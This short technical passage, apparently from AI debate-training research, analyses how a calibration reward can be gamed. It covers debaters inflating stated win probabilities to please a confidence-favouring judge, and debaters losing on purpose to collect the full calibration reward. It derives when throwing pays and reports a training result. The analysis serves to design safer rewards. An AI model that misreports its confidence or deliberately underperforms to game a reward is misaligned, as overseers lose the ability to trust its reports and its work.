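A proper scoring rule no longer encourages honest estimates if the model is also rewarded for sounding confident. Suppose a judge sees the estimates and favours confident debaters, so that stating a probability c of winning adds 0.4c to a debater's reward. The debater then does best by adding 20 percentage points to its true estimate, so an honest 50% becomes 70%. This would be strategic misreporting, and hiding the estimates from the judge would correct it, but better knowledge of the opponent wouldn't.

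A debater could also make its prediction come true by losing on purpose. If it says 0% and then argues badly, it collects the full reward for calibration. Let a win be worth 1 and the calibration reward have a weight of w. An honest debater with a chance p of winning has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so its expected reward is

p + w(1 − p(1 − p))

while one that throws the debate gets w. Throwing it pays only if w is greater than 1 / (1 − p), which is 2 for an even contest and 1.25 for a debater with a 20% chance. A weight of 1 or less is therefore always safe. Hathidara gave success and calibration equal weight, and the agents' success rate stayed at 19% to 20%, about the same as before training.
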